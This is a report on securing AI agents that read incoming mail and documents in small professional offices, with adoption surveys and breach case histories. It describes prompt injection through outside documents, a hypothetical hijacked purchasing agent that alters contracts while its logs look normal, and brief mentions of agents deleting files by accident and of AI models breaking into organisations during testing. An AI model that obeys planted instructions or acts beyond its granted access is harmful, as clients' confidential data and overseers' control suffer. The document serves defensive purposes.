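# Securing document-reading AI agents in law firms, clinics, accountancies and small public agencies without security staff

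## What is an AI agent pipeline, and what does a security team do for one?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that can carry out a task in several steps using tools to read files, search records or send email. Law firms, clinics, accountancies and small public agencies now use agents to handle incoming paperwork. An agent can open a letter, work out whom it concerns, file it and draft an answer. Anyone could have written that letter, and the agent reading it often has access to the office's mailbox and confidential records. Large organisations employ people to monitor software like this, but most small ones don't. *Cybersecurity Practices for Small Health Care Organizations*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), assumes that a small practice generally has no dedicated IT or security staff.

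*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) gives a description of agents shared by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An agentic system relies on an AI model to interpret a situation, make decisions and take actions without continuous human direction. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces text for someone to use, an agent can also act through software attached to it. *When AI agents go rogue and breach security* (Martin, 2026) offers lawyers a rougher test, under which any tool that holds a password to one of the firm's systems, browses the web for the firm or can save files is an agent, whatever the vendor calls it. Taken literally, this test would include a backup program, but an office making a list of its agents does little harm by including one tool too many.

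### One letter, from inbox to reply

Suppose a five-person law firm represents someone hurt in a car accident. The other driver's insurer emails a scanned letter proposing dates for a medical examination and asking for treatment records.

The agent starts when the message arrives in the practice's shared mailbox. It reaches the mailbox through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another system. The attachment is a picture of a page, so text-recognition software (or the model itself, if it can read images) turns it into text. The model receives this text together with the office's standing instructions about filing letters and noting deadlines. It picks out the claim number and uses a search tool to find the matching case file. It saves the letter there, enters the proposed dates in the calendar, and leaves a reply in the drafts folder. A lawyer reads the draft, corrects it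 and sends it. This is an approval step, a point where the agent must wait for a person to allow an action.

The agent pipeline is this whole chain, from the incoming document through the model and its tools to the resulting record or action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give two reasons for looking at the whole chain and not just the model. Every added component gives an attacker another possible way in, and a fault in one step carries over to the next. Even without an attacker, if the model misreads the claim number, the letter goes into another client's file, and the reply may then draw on that client's details.

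The insurer's letter is an outside document, meaning any text the agent reads that someone outside the office wrote or could have altered. Outside documents also include email signatures, invoices, web pages that the agent looks up and forms that clients fill in. A PDF that a colleague forwards is still an outside document if the colleague got it from someone outside the office.

What the agent can do with such a document depends on its access. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sorts an agent's tools into read tools, which let it see content, and write tools, which let it change something. In the law practice, the agent needs read access to open the mailbox and search the case files. It needs write access to save the letter, add dates to the calendar and store a draft. Sending the reply would also need write access, but this practice leaves that to a person.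 Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that it obeys them instead of its user. According to Anthropic, it succeeds only where the agent can also take some harmful action.

### The work of a security function

A security function is the people and routines that control access, check vendors, watch logs and respond to incidents. In a hospital group, it may be a department. For the pipeline above, it has six tasks.

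A security team starts with an inventory, because nobody can restrict or update a tool they don't know about. The entry for the letter-reading agent would list the agent, the text-recognition software, each connector, the account the agent runs under and the person who switched it on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that operators keep such a registry and periodically compare it with what is running.

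Access settings determine how much damage a mistaken or hijacked agent can do. This agent needs to read one shared mailbox, search open cases, save letters and calendar entries, and write drafts. It doesn't need to send the drafts, or to have access to the partners' own mailboxes or the firm's bank account. The agencies give two examples of access that is too broad, a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the chain and gains the agent's access. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. This risk is why a security team checks access again after the first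 week.

Vendor review happens before the office signs a contract and again at renewal. The reviewer asks where the vendor processes the letters, how long it keeps them and what records it can supply if something goes wrong. Martin says firms should also put these questions to their vendors' vendors. He cites this summer's incidents in which AI models broke into real organisations during testing, and one testing firm's misconfiguration caused problems at two AI laboratories.

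HHS advises small practices to let their computers install security fixes automatically, and that advice also applies to the machines an agent runs on. Agents need further attention because the vendor can change the product itself. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic changed where Cowork, its agent for office work, runs some tasks. On the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, new tasks that people start in the desktop version now run on Anthropic's servers instead of the customer's own computer. A security team would read that notice and check whether its earlier decisions about client files still made sense.

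Log monitoring means reading the record of what the agent opened, which tools it used and what it changed. In the law practice, a reviewer would look for case files the agent opened that were unrelated to that day's post, or drafts to unfamiliar addresses. This is hard because, as the agencies warn, agent logs are long and repetitive, and much of their content is of no use to a supervisor.

A security team also handles incident response. Someone must have the authority to declare an incident, switch the agent off and cancel its passwords, and someone must know whom the office has to notify and by when. Martin suggests that firms settle these points before an incident, and also check whether their cyber insurance covers activity their own systems started.

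### What trained reviewers looked for at Syracuse

Syracuse University, in New York State, has staff who do this work. In February 2026 it published their reasoning about Cowork, an agent that works through the files in a folder the user chooses to produce a result the user describes. The university's *Claude Cowork* gives six reasons for keeping the product switched off for everyone.

The reviewers called the lack of central logs their most critical concern. Cowork also stored its conversations on each user's own machine, outside the university's rules on keeping and deleting data. It could read, change or permanently delete anything in a folder a user opened to it, and a user might open a folder of student records by mistake. Malicious text in a file or web page might steer it, and the reviewers mentioned cases in which it had deleted files by accident. Administrators could only turn it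 on or off for the whole university, not for individual departments. Anthropic still labelled the product a research preview.

The reviewers objected mostly to what the agent could access and were concerned about whether anyone at the university could see or limit what it did. These objections were not about the quality of Cowork's work, in which the reviewers saw "compelling productivity potential".

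Anthropic has since added some logging, and Syracuse University (2026) told its staff on August 6 that Cowork was now available. The university's *Syracuse Bolsters Claude Enterprise with Claude Code and Claude Cowork* says people can request access once they have watched a training video. Its *Claude, for everyone at Syracuse* tells users to check Cowork's output before passing it on, and not to give Claude's browser extension control of a system that holds student records or personnel files. The announcement does not explain what happened to each of the six objections. A small office can still ask the February questions, but it would have to find the current answers itself.

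### The same tasks in a five-person practice

A five-person practice has no reviewers. It has an owner, who is usually also its busiest professional, and an office manager. It buys software from vendors, and it may pay a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs its computers and accounts for a fee. NSA and CISA's *Mitigate Risks from Managed Service Providers in Cloud Environments* (2024) lists backup, infrastructure management and security monitoring among the services such firms sell, though a small office may not have bought all of them. Offices vary, but a plausible division of labour looks like this:

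| Task | Who does it | What easily goes undone |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The office manager lists subscriptions; the provider lists computers and accounts | Adding agents that arrive as a new feature of existing software |
| Access settings | Whoever set the agent up, often the owner | Going back to narrow them |
| Vendor review | The owner, who signs the contract | Asking about subcontractors and records |
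| Updates | The vendor updates the agent; the provider updates the computers | Reading the notices of what changed |
| Log monitoring | The provider, if the contract covers it; otherwise nobody | Looking at the agent's own log |
| Incident response | The owner, with a call to the provider | Writing the plan beforehand |

The surveys cited here cover security in general, not agents, and some are old. In the American Bar Association's 2021 survey, according to Attorney at Work, 80% of solo lawyers had primary responsibility for their firm's security. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that only 44% of micro businesses had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier.

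An office with an IT provider may still misjudge what it has bought. AAPC, an association for medical coders, interviewed security analyst Jen Stone about small practices. She said many people believe "their IT people are cybersecurity professionals", which she called a critical misunderstanding. Another interviewee had seen practices where the doctor's spouse, niece or nephew became the IT person by default. CISA, the US cyber security agency, warns executives in *Risk Considerations for Managed Service Provider Customers* that outsourcing IT does not absolve them of managing the risk. CISA (2022) and its partners therefore want contracts to spell out who owns each security role. For an agent, the contract would name the person who reads its log.

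Log monitoring and incident response look weakest in the figures. Across all sizes, 30% of UK businesses monitor what their users do, according to the UK government survey. ALPS Insurance reports that in the 2021 bar association survey, 12% of solo firms and 21% of firms with two to nine lawyers had an incident response plan, compared with 80% of firms with a hundred or more. Later figures show little sign of rapid improvement. The ABA Journal reports that 34% of all respondents had a plan in 2023, about the same as in 2021, and ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* gives 25% for UK businesses in the 2025/26 survey.

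PAHCOM, an association for medical office managers, suggests formally naming one staff member as the security contact, then working through a plan that takes an hour a week. That would probably be enough time to do the inventory and check access settings, but it seems unlikely to be enough to also review the logs of an agent that handles every letter.

### Why these four kinds of office belong together

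Many small businesses, such as florists, lack security staff and could connect the same agent to their mailboxes. Law firms, clinics, accountancies and small public agencies differ because they mostly hold other people's confidential information, such as a client's account of an accident, a biopsy result, a tax return or an application for housing support. When an agent leaks one of these, the person harmed is usually someone who didn't choose the software.

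These offices also cannot refuse documents from strangers. A lawyer has to read what the other side sends, and a clinic has to open referral letters from hospitals it has never dealt with. Accountants work from invoices that their clients' suppliers wrote, and a public agency must accept forms from any resident. The usual advice to distrust unexpected attachments is therefore of limited use to them.

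Legal duties apply to even the smallest of these organisations. Martin cites the bar association's model rules, which require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information and have no exemption for small firms. ASPR's *Small Health Care Organization Cybersecurity Guidance* notes that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does allow "flexibility of approach" according to an organisation's size, complexity and capability. A two-doctor clinic may therefore meet a requirement by simpler means than a hospital, but it still has to meet it.

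Public agencies fit this grouping least well. They depend on public budgets, and the Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure* found that 68% of US state, local, tribal and territorial bodies cannot afford to address their major security priorities. But some small jurisdictions can call on shared monitoring centres and state-backed advisers. This help may not be enough. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 63% of state security chiefs were not very confident that local government and public universities could protect public data, up from 35% in 2022.

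All four have the same difficulty with the official advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An office that followed this strictly would not let its agent read most of its incoming post. In the same month, ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) pointed chartered accountants in England and Wales to joint official guidance on agents.

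## How do small professional offices come to use these agents?

Agents reach small offices by four routes. The owner can give a general assistant access to files and mail, switch on an agent inside software the office already has, or pay a managed service provider to install one. Employees can bring in AI through their own accounts, with or without the owner's knowledge. The route largely determines whether anyone checks what an agent can access before it starts reading documents.

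### A general assistant with access to files and mail

Claude Cowork, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT are general products that can read an office's documents once someone connects them. On May 12, 2026, Anthropic announced more than 20 connectors to legal software, including the document stores iManage and NetDocuments (*Claude per il settore legale*, 2026). Anthropic says Claude can also flag contract requests in incoming Outlook mail, draft responses and schedule follow-ups. A small firm could combine these products and connectors into something close to the letter-reading agent without writing any software.

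The owner of a small office usually decides whether to use an agent, and the only checks beforehand are those the owner thinks to make. In medicine, for example, doctors in private practice research products and arrange contracts themselves, while hospitals do this for the doctors they employ (Robeznieks, 2025, *Ready for health AI?*, American Medical Association).

What an agent can read at first depends on the product. Cowork starts with the folder a user chooses, and connectors give it access to more. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator has to enable the legal connectors, but in a five-person practice that may be the same person who wants them. ChatGPT starts with what a user types or uploads, and can read a mailbox only after someone connects it. Copilot works within the permissions its user already has, so if a receptionist's account can open every client folder, the receptionist's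 Copilot can too. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem*, which advises managed service providers, therefore recommends reviewing those permissions.

In its May announcement, Anthropic wrote that legal professionals had become the "most engaged" Cowork users of any knowledge-work function, but it did not define engagement. Some coverage suggested that lawyers were now the largest group of users, including PYMNTS's *Anthropic Scales Legal AI as Lawyers Become Cowork's Top Users*. Anthropic's usage data don't support that claim. *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that only 1.3% of 1.2 million sessions from May 11 to 31 were classified as legal and compliance work, against 33.4% for business processes and operations. The 1.3% probably understates lawyers' use, because Anthropic sorted sessions by task and not by occupation, so a lawyer reconciling a spreadsheet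 would count under operations.

### An agent inside software the office already has

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, also sells CoCounsel Legal. Constellation Research's *Thomson Reuters brings agentic AI to legal workflows* describes it as an agent that answers legal questions, drafts reports and helps with discovery and depositions. For accountants, the company planned to add a system called Ready to Review that drafts and validates tax returns, according to *Thomson Reuters Launches Agentic AI With CoCounsel for Tax Professionals*. Clio, whose software many small law firms use to manage cases and billing, bought the maker of the legal AI product Vincent for $1 billion. Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* says Clio promised new AI features as a result.

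Robeznieks interviewed the chief medical officer of a Wisconsin medical group with 30 physicians and 60 nurse practitioners. The group uses AI tools for scheduling, billing, admissions to nursing facilities and processing faxes. The faxes come from outside the group, and few people would think of a fax tool as an AI agent.

Some offices get an agent when a vendor adds one to software they already use, and the office decides whether to turn it on. Offices often rely on their trust in the existing product instead of reviewing the agent separately. Among firms that had adopted AI made for legal work, 52% gave as a reason that it was part of trusted software they already used, according to LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). That trust may be reasonable, but the office formed it when the software only stored records. An agent added later can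 usually reach the records the product already holds, which in a clinic could include every patient's records.

### Employees' own accounts

An employee may start using an AI tool without anyone else approving or checking it. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) draws on 35 responses from Pennsylvania, mostly from senior staff in townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. More than half said their workplace had rolled out business tools such as Copilot. More than a quarter said they also used free personal accounts for work, so providing an approved tool doesn't necessarily stop employees from using personal ones.

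Managers may not notice when staff use unapproved AI. In April 2026 a research firm surveyed 100 leaders of UK law firms and 100 practitioners for Access Legal, a software vendor. Legal Support Network reports that 59% of fee earners admitted using unapproved AI for client work, while 68% of leaders said they could see all AI use at their firm. The survey was not limited to small firms, and the owner of a three-person practice may know more about what colleagues do than the leader of a larger firm.

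Cost probably plays a part. An American Bar Association task force warned that solo lawyers and small firms may use consumer products because they cannot afford more secure ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026).

Most of this use is still chat, in which an employee pastes in a letter and copies out the answer. The AI receives only what the employee gives it. But Anthropic offers Cowork to all Claude users, so an employee could also use a personal account to give an agent access to a folder of client files. The office would then have an agent that is not listed in any inventory.

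### Installation by a managed service provider

The owner approves the purchase, and the provider sets up the product and its permissions. Petri describes clients who believe their provider is responsible for AI when nobody has agreed to that. The vendor can secure its platform and the provider can secure the office's Microsoft accounts, but neither controls what staff paste into a public chatbot.

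Petri also says that providers have historically done "a terrible job" of governance. It advises them to agree with each client on which tools are approved, what data must stay out of them and how to review incidents. Petri estimates that software to block unapproved AI costs about $6 to $8 per seat, so a small office would have to choose to pay for it. Without this governance, the agent starts with whatever access its user already had. No professional body appears to have counted how many small offices get agents this way.

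### How many offices use AI, and how many use agents

Law has the best data on AI use. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's lawyers use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel.

The most useful survey for understanding small firms comes from 8am, which sells software to lawyers. More than 1,300 legal professionals replied in September and October 2025. LawSites reports that 45% were solo practitioners and 38% came from firms of two to five lawyers. Overall, 69% personally used generative AI for work, up from 31% the year before, but only 46% said their firm had adopted general-purpose tools. 8am reports the same 69% rate for people in solo practices and firms of two to five lawyers, and higher use in larger firms. Clio's 2026 survey found that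 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms used AI, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). Clio and 8am both sell AI products, but their results are close to the Texas bar's.

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority reported that only 14% of sole practitioners and small firms used AI. *Sole practitioners' and small firms' use of technology and innovation* covered 138 firms, each with four or fewer partners and a turnover below £400,000.

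In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 doctors who answered said at least one of 17 listed uses of AI was already part of their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The report's headline figure is 81%, but that includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Drafting replies to patients' messages is one of the listed uses closest to the work of a mail-reading agent, and 19% had adopted it, up from 9%.

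Only 11% of the AMA's respondents worked in solo practice, and the report has no separate usage figure for them. Robeznieks gives earlier figures of 64% for doctors in private practice and 72% for employed doctors. Both must use the broader measure, since only 48% of all doctors reported actual use in 2024. Private practice in these figures also includes large groups, so we can learn little from them about a two-doctor clinic.

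Accounting has a large benchmarking survey of pay, revenue and firm management, but its published findings on AI are about attitudes, not use. The survey covered 1,073 firms, 81% of them with less than $5 million in fees, according to Journal of Accountancy's *MAP Survey finds big jumps in CPA firm starting pay*. Among firms with under $1.5 million, the largest group said they were watching developments and planned to adopt AI and automation later, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Key small firm insights in the 2025 National MAP Survey* (2025). The claim that 84% of US accounting firms use AI counts a firm that drafts an occasional email with AI the same as one that runs agents in its tax work, according to MY-CPE's *Why "84% of CPA & Accounting Firms Use AI" Isn't Telling the Whole Story* (2026).

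Few figures exist on AI use in small public agencies. Two-thirds of the Pennsylvania respondents used generative AI at least monthly, but Silva and colleagues call their sample small and self-selected. A 2024 survey by the International City/County Management Association drew 635 responses, only 12 of them from places with fewer than 5,000 people. Such places make up about three-quarters of US municipalities, according to Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026). Of those 12 towns, 92% reported using AI, with a margin of error above 27 percentage points. They were also probably unusual in having a professional manager with time to answer, since in many small towns a clerk handles the payroll, permits and computers.

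Nearly all these surveys count any use of AI, but Thomson Reuters asked about agents separately when it surveyed more than 1,500 law firms, tax firms, corporate departments and government bodies. While 40% of respondents said their organisation used generative AI (*2026 AI in Professional Services Report*, 2026), only 15% already used agentic AI and nearly a third had no plans to (Furman, *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*). Among law firms, fewer than 20% used agentic AI and half were planning or considering it (Warren, 2026, *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*).

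Firms of one to ten lawyers supplied 45% of the legal responses, according to NY Daily Record (2026), so these figures are relevant to small offices. They are probably too low by now, because the report was out by mid-February 2026 and Anthropic had launched Cowork only in January. Some respondents may also have had an agent without calling it one, like the clinic with the fax tool.

### Policies, vendor reviews and people in charge

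The North Carolina Bar Association reports that 57% of solo practitioners and 55% of small firms in Clio's survey had no AI policy. In the 8am survey, 43% of respondents said their firm had no policy and no plans for one, 9% said it had a written policy that it actively enforced, and 54% said it offered no training in responsible AI use and did not plan to. A lawyer working alone may manage without a written policy, but the 8am respondents also included paralegals and office staff, who would need to know which tools they may use. Australian firms seem further along. McNamara (2026) reports in *More than 1 in 2 Aussie law firms have clear AI policies* that just over half have a clear policy, though this varies with firm size.

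Local governments are less prepared. Although 96% of mayors are interested in using AI, 10% have assigned staff to it, and 9% of local governments have a formal AI policy (Jordan, 2026: *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*). The nearest figure for medicine is that 32% of physician assistants said their workplace had clear guidelines for safe use (Physicians Practice, 2026).

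None of these surveys measured how many small offices review a vendor before connecting an agent. The ABA Journal reported the closest substitute, a 2023 American Bar Association finding that 29% of lawyers said their firm had undergone a full security assessment by an outside company. Such an assessment might not cover the firm's vendors.

In the association's 2021 survey, only 13% of firms with 100 to 499 lawyers had a security officer with primary responsibility, according to PK Tech, an IT company. A five-person firm is unlikely to have one. Small accountancies do worry about data security, which sole practitioners and firms of up to ten people ranked among their top four concerns in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA Top Issues Survey*.

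### Why offices adopt AI anyway

Users mostly report saving time. In the 8am survey, 38% of those who used generative AI said it saved them one to five hours a week, and 14% said six to ten. Another third said their work improved even though they saved no time. Only 6% reported no benefit. Among doctors, 42% said AI had reduced their administrative work, up from 37% a year earlier, according to HIT Consultant (2026). These figures are users' own estimates, and they cover chatbots as well as agents.

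The time saved also depends on who does the work. The AMA's Margaret Lozovatsky told Robeznieks that doctors often took longer to correct an AI-drafted reply to a patient than to write one themselves, while nurses and medical assistants loved the same tool.

Staff shortages make those hours more valuable. Hiring experienced staff was the top concern of accounting firms with 11 to 30 workers in the Top Issues survey. Tyler Technologies' *AI at the Local Level* describes local government leaders looking to AI to support overstretched teams, though Tyler sells software to those governments.

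Competition seems to matter less to the smallest offices. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that competition was the main reason law firms adopted AI in a survey of more than 700 lawyers. But in the 8am survey, which covered mostly very small firms, 39% felt no pressure to keep up with competitors and 29% felt very little. Few clients were asking for lower prices because of AI, either.

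Saving time is therefore the better reason for a small office to use these agents. If each person in a five-person practice saved three hours a week, the practice would gain fifteen hours, about as much as a part-time assistant works. One of those hours would cover the weekly security work that PAHCOM recommends.

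## How are these offices usually breached?

Attackers often get into professional offices through an ordinary employee account. They trick someone into granting access or steal a password, then copy whatever the account can open. Sometimes they break into a supplier instead and take data belonging to many of its customers at once. The published reports on the breaches below don't involve an office's own AI agent, but the attackers went after the same mailboxes and client files that an agent would read.

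### Law firms

In October 2026, hackers posing as IT staff made urgent calls to lawyers at some of Canada's largest firms. They broke into at least four: McCarthy Tétrault, Bennett Jones, Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg, and Borden Ladner Gervais. The callers claimed to be dealing with an expired password or a critical software update, and patiently talked the lawyers through the supposed fix. Many of the calls came through Microsoft Teams, while others showed the IT department's real phone number.

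At least seven employees let hackers into four Canadian law firms, according to Globe and Mail reporting quoted in *Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked* (Bressler, 2026). Four worked at McCarthy, two at Bennett Jones and one at Davies, and the number at Borden Ladner Gervais is unclear. A source directly involved told the newspaper that the hackers took 31,000 files from McCarthy. Bennett Jones lost reports on revenue from clients and some general descriptions of its work for them, but the hackers did not get into the system that holds its legal files.

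These firms are much better defended than a small practice. Their security spending probably exceeds the yearly revenue of scores of smaller Canadian firms, according to The Globe and Mail. Callers still deceived seven people, though the spending may have helped afterwards. The hackers entered McCarthy on October 22, and the firm began notifying clients on October 25, according to Balakrishnan (2026), in *Scammers are infiltrating Bay Street with social engineering*.

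The damage also spread to small firms. A lawyer who owns a small practice told Balakrishnan that a large firm the lawyer had not worked with in years called on November 3. Hackers had obtained the lawyer's address and banking details from the large firm's files. The lawyer said replacing a business account is a huge job because it can affect payroll, clients and vendors. Having once worked at a large firm, the lawyer could see how the trick succeeded, since lawyers with heavy workloads and fewer support staff are in "survival mode" when the hackers call.

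Large American firms have also lost data through social engineering, which means tricking people into granting access or revealing information. An attacker used it on an employee of Troutman Pepper Locke, which has more than 1,600 lawyers, and a lawsuit seeks compensation for about 37,000 people, as Manins (2026) reports in *Large Atlanta law firm hit with data breach and associated lawsuit*. That breach and a separate attack on Baker McKenzie affected nearly 90,000 people in total, according to eSecurity Planet's *Baker McKenzie, Troutman* (2026). The FBI had warned law firms in 2025 about a group that poses as IT staff, uses legitimate remote-access software, which antivirus programs tend to ignore, and has sent people to offices.

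In a five-person practice, the caller would more likely pose as the managed service provider. Staff might notice something wrong if they know the voice of the provider's technician, but probably not if they have only dealt with a call centre.

Small firms do suffer breaches, although their notices often contain little detail about the cause. Dubroff, Easley & Lovell is a family law firm in Oakland, California, with about nine employees, according to Strauss Borrelli, a law firm that brings data breach claims. An intruder may have copied its files between September 2 and September 22, 2025, the day the firm discovered the breach, according to Emery Reddy, which also represents people affected by breaches. The firm wrote in its *Notice of Data Breach* that an unauthorised actor had gained access to its systems, which could mean anything from a stolen password to a software flaw.

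X-Copper, a Canadian firm that defends people against traffic tickets and criminal charges, told its customers that around June 8, 2026, hackers used stolen login details and malware to lock the firm out of its own data, and may have copied personal information first. The firm's email appears in SeekYourSounds' *X-Copper legal firm says June data breach may have accessed personal information* (2026).

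A breach at a law firm can also expose far more people than the firm has clients. The breach at Davies, McFarland & Carroll, a Pittsburgh firm unrelated to the Canadian Davies, affected more than 50,000 people, according to Lynch Carpenter (2025), a law firm looking into claims. The Pittsburgh firm wrote in its *Notice Regarding Data Security Incident* that the intruder had reached "a limited number of files". Both can be true, because one spreadsheet or set of medical records from a lawsuit may name thousands of people.

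An intruder had access to the systems of Dill Dill Stonbraker & Hutchings in October and November 2025. According to an account Bressler quotes, the firm determined on June 1, 2026 that the breach might have affected personal information, issued its notice on October 22, and faced a proposed class action five days later. People whose data the intruder may have taken therefore had no warning from the firm for most of a year.

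Nobody appears to keep a full count of law firm breaches. American firms have had dozens of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel, McDermott Hit By Data Breaches* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike estimates that hacks of the legal industry have doubled since 2023. Both figures probably miss many small firms, whose breaches rarely make the news.

### Stolen logins and single mailboxes

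In phishing, an attacker sends a message that lures someone into giving up login details. Attackers have adapted it to get past logins that also require a code from a phone. In one version, the message links to a fake sign-in page that passes everything the victim types to the real service. The real service accepts the password and code, and the attacker keeps the signed-in session. *AiTM Phishing Becomes Top Initial Access Threat to Law Firms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this is now the most common way attackers get into law firms, and that identity, meaning accounts and logins, was behind 56% of the threats to them.

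An attacker who gets into one mailbox may not need to go any further to reach private data. Garlington, Lohn & Robinson traced its July 2024 incident to one employee's email account. The firm warned in its *Notice of Data Security Incident* (2025) that the breach might have disclosed information about clients and other parties to their cases. A breach at a law firm can therefore expose private data about people who never hired it, such as the opposing party in a lawsuit.

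An attacker can also use the mailbox to reach new victims. Williams Hart Boundas's *Important Security Notification* (2025) reports that the firm discovered in June 2025 that one of its accounts had sent and received phishing emails. Any client who received one from that account would have seen a familiar address. An office therefore can't safely assume that a document from a known contact is harmless, whether a person or an agent will read it.

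### Clinics

Public records of breaches are fuller for medicine than for law. US clinics, hospitals and their suppliers must report health data breaches to HHS, which lists those affecting 500 or more people on a public portal. Medcurity's *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026) counted 283 such reports from January 1 to June 5, 2026. Hacking and other IT incidents accounted for 246 of them, or 87%. Theft, loss and improper disposal together accounted for two.

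Of the 100 most recent medical breach reports, 69 involved network servers and 15 involved email, so stolen mailboxes make up a smaller share of medical breaches than the law firm cases suggest. But "network server" only describes where the data was, and an attacker can reach a server with a stolen password.

Medcurity, which sells risk analysis to clinics, describes its data inconsistently. It says reports submitted after mid-January were not yet visible when it collected the figures, but it lists several large breaches from February and March. Its totals are best read as approximate.

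The median breach in the count affected 2,451 people, down from 4,078 in the first half of 2025. Medcurity infers from this that the typical victim is now something like a specialty practice with three to five clinicians. But the number of people affected is weak evidence of an organisation's size, because a hospital could lose a single mailbox containing 2,451 names and a solo doctor could lose twenty years of patient records. The portal also leaves out breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, which would include many at the smallest clinics.

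Individual cases are better evidence that small practices get hacked. The HIPAA Journal's *Data Breaches Announced by Five Small Healthcare Organizations* (2026) covers four practices and an insurance agency. Intruders were in the systems of Family Medical Associates of Raleigh, North Carolina, intermittently from April 18 to 20, 2026, and the practice identified a possible incident on May 7. A ransomware group claimed responsibility. Another group claimed the attack on an oral surgery practice in Arkansas. That group steals files and threatens to publish them but doesn't lock the victim's computers, so the theft is easier to miss.

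In two of the other cases, someone broke into a single email account. The breach at a small optometry practice in Texas involved 933 residents of the state. The insurance agency gave HHS a provisional figure of at least 500 people while it continued to review the mailbox.

A clinic may also have to respond to a breach at one of its suppliers. TriZetto Provider Solutions processes insurance claims for medical practices, and its breach affected 3,433,965 people, the largest in Medcurity's list for early 2026. Practices that used TriZetto had to find out whether their patients were among them and check their contracts to see who would notify patients and HHS. Medcurity points out that the clinic remains responsible for notifying patients even when the supplier is at fault. A small practice can't inspect its supplier's logs, so it depends on the supplier to say whose records the attackers took.

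The portal makes it hard to tell how often suppliers cause breaches. Medcurity describes ransomware that arrives through a supplier as the dominant route, but suppliers filed only 11% of the 2026 reports. Some of the clinics' reports may also trace back to a supplier. On October 24, 2025, for example, five urology and oncology practices in different states reported hacks of their network servers. Medcurity suspects a shared supplier, which is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the portal lists one break-in as five breaches.

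### Accountancies

Accountants hold the details a thief needs to file a false tax return or empty a bank account. On September 19, 2025, an intruder accessed files at the accounting firm Hamill & Kaplan that contained names, Social Security numbers and bank details. Clients heard about it almost a year later, according to Emery Reddy. Hamill & Kaplan has not published the number of people affected, but at least 500 of them live in California.

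A breach at the accounting firm Hallisey & D'Agostino in September and October 2025 affected more than 16,000 people, according to Class Action U's *Hallisey & D'Agostino Data Breach*. The firm sent notices on April 17, 2026, according to Strauss Borrelli's *Hallisey & D'Agostino Data Breach Investigation* (2026), which cites a filing with Maine's attorney general. The filing lists the cause as an "external system breach", which does not help other accountants decide what to fix.

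Like the Canadian law firms, large accountancies have been breached despite having specialist security staff. In November 2026, KPMG Canada disclosed that a third party had gained access to some clients' tax documents (Griffin, 2026, *KPMG Canada says client documents compromised in cybersecurity breach*).

### Public agencies

Public agencies often share software, so an attack on one supplier can reach many of them. Hackers attacked court management software from Thomson Reuters, which also sells CoCounsel. The attack affected files from court systems in 11 US states, the US Virgin Islands and Canada, and may have exposed sealed documents, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Cyberattack Hits North American Courts*. CBA National Magazine's *Ontario Courts' case management system hacked* (2026) describes what is probably the Canadian part of the same attack. A county court that uses such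 a system can set strong passwords for its clerks, but it cannot control the supplier's defences.

Agencies also collect documents directly from the public. In November 2026, hackers broke into myColorado, the state's app for digital IDs and document storage, and accessed files that users had uploaded. The breach may have affected about 100,000 people, according to *100,000 Potentially Impacted by Colorado Data Breach* (Arghire, 2026). A township office is far smaller than Colorado's state government, but if it takes applications online, it builds up a similar store of residents' documents. The clerk who looks after a small town's computers might also have to work out whom to notify after a breach.

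### The months after discovery

Offices in these cases often noticed a break-in within weeks, then took months to work out whose data was involved. Dubroff noticed within 20 days, and the Raleigh practice noticed 19 days after the first known access. Lonich Patton Ehrlich Policastri, a California law firm, noticed within about a day and emailed its clients an *Important Notice of Data Breach* (2025) four weeks later.

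Attacks are sometimes obvious. Farrell Fritz's *Notice of Data Security Event* describes a network disruption, and Midkiff, Muncie & Ross (2026) reported unusual activity that interrupted access to some of its systems. Staff would quickly notice either problem but still not know what the intruder had copied.

| Office | Noticed a problem | Later step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonich Patton Ehrlich Policastri | November 16, 2025 | Told clients, December 15, 2025 | 4 weeks |
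| Dubroff, Easley & Lovell (Emery Reddy) | September 22, 2025 | Confirmed personal data might be involved, November 12, 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Davies, McFarland & Carroll | May 22, 2025 | Confirmed files with personal data were involved, September 25, 2025 | 4 months |
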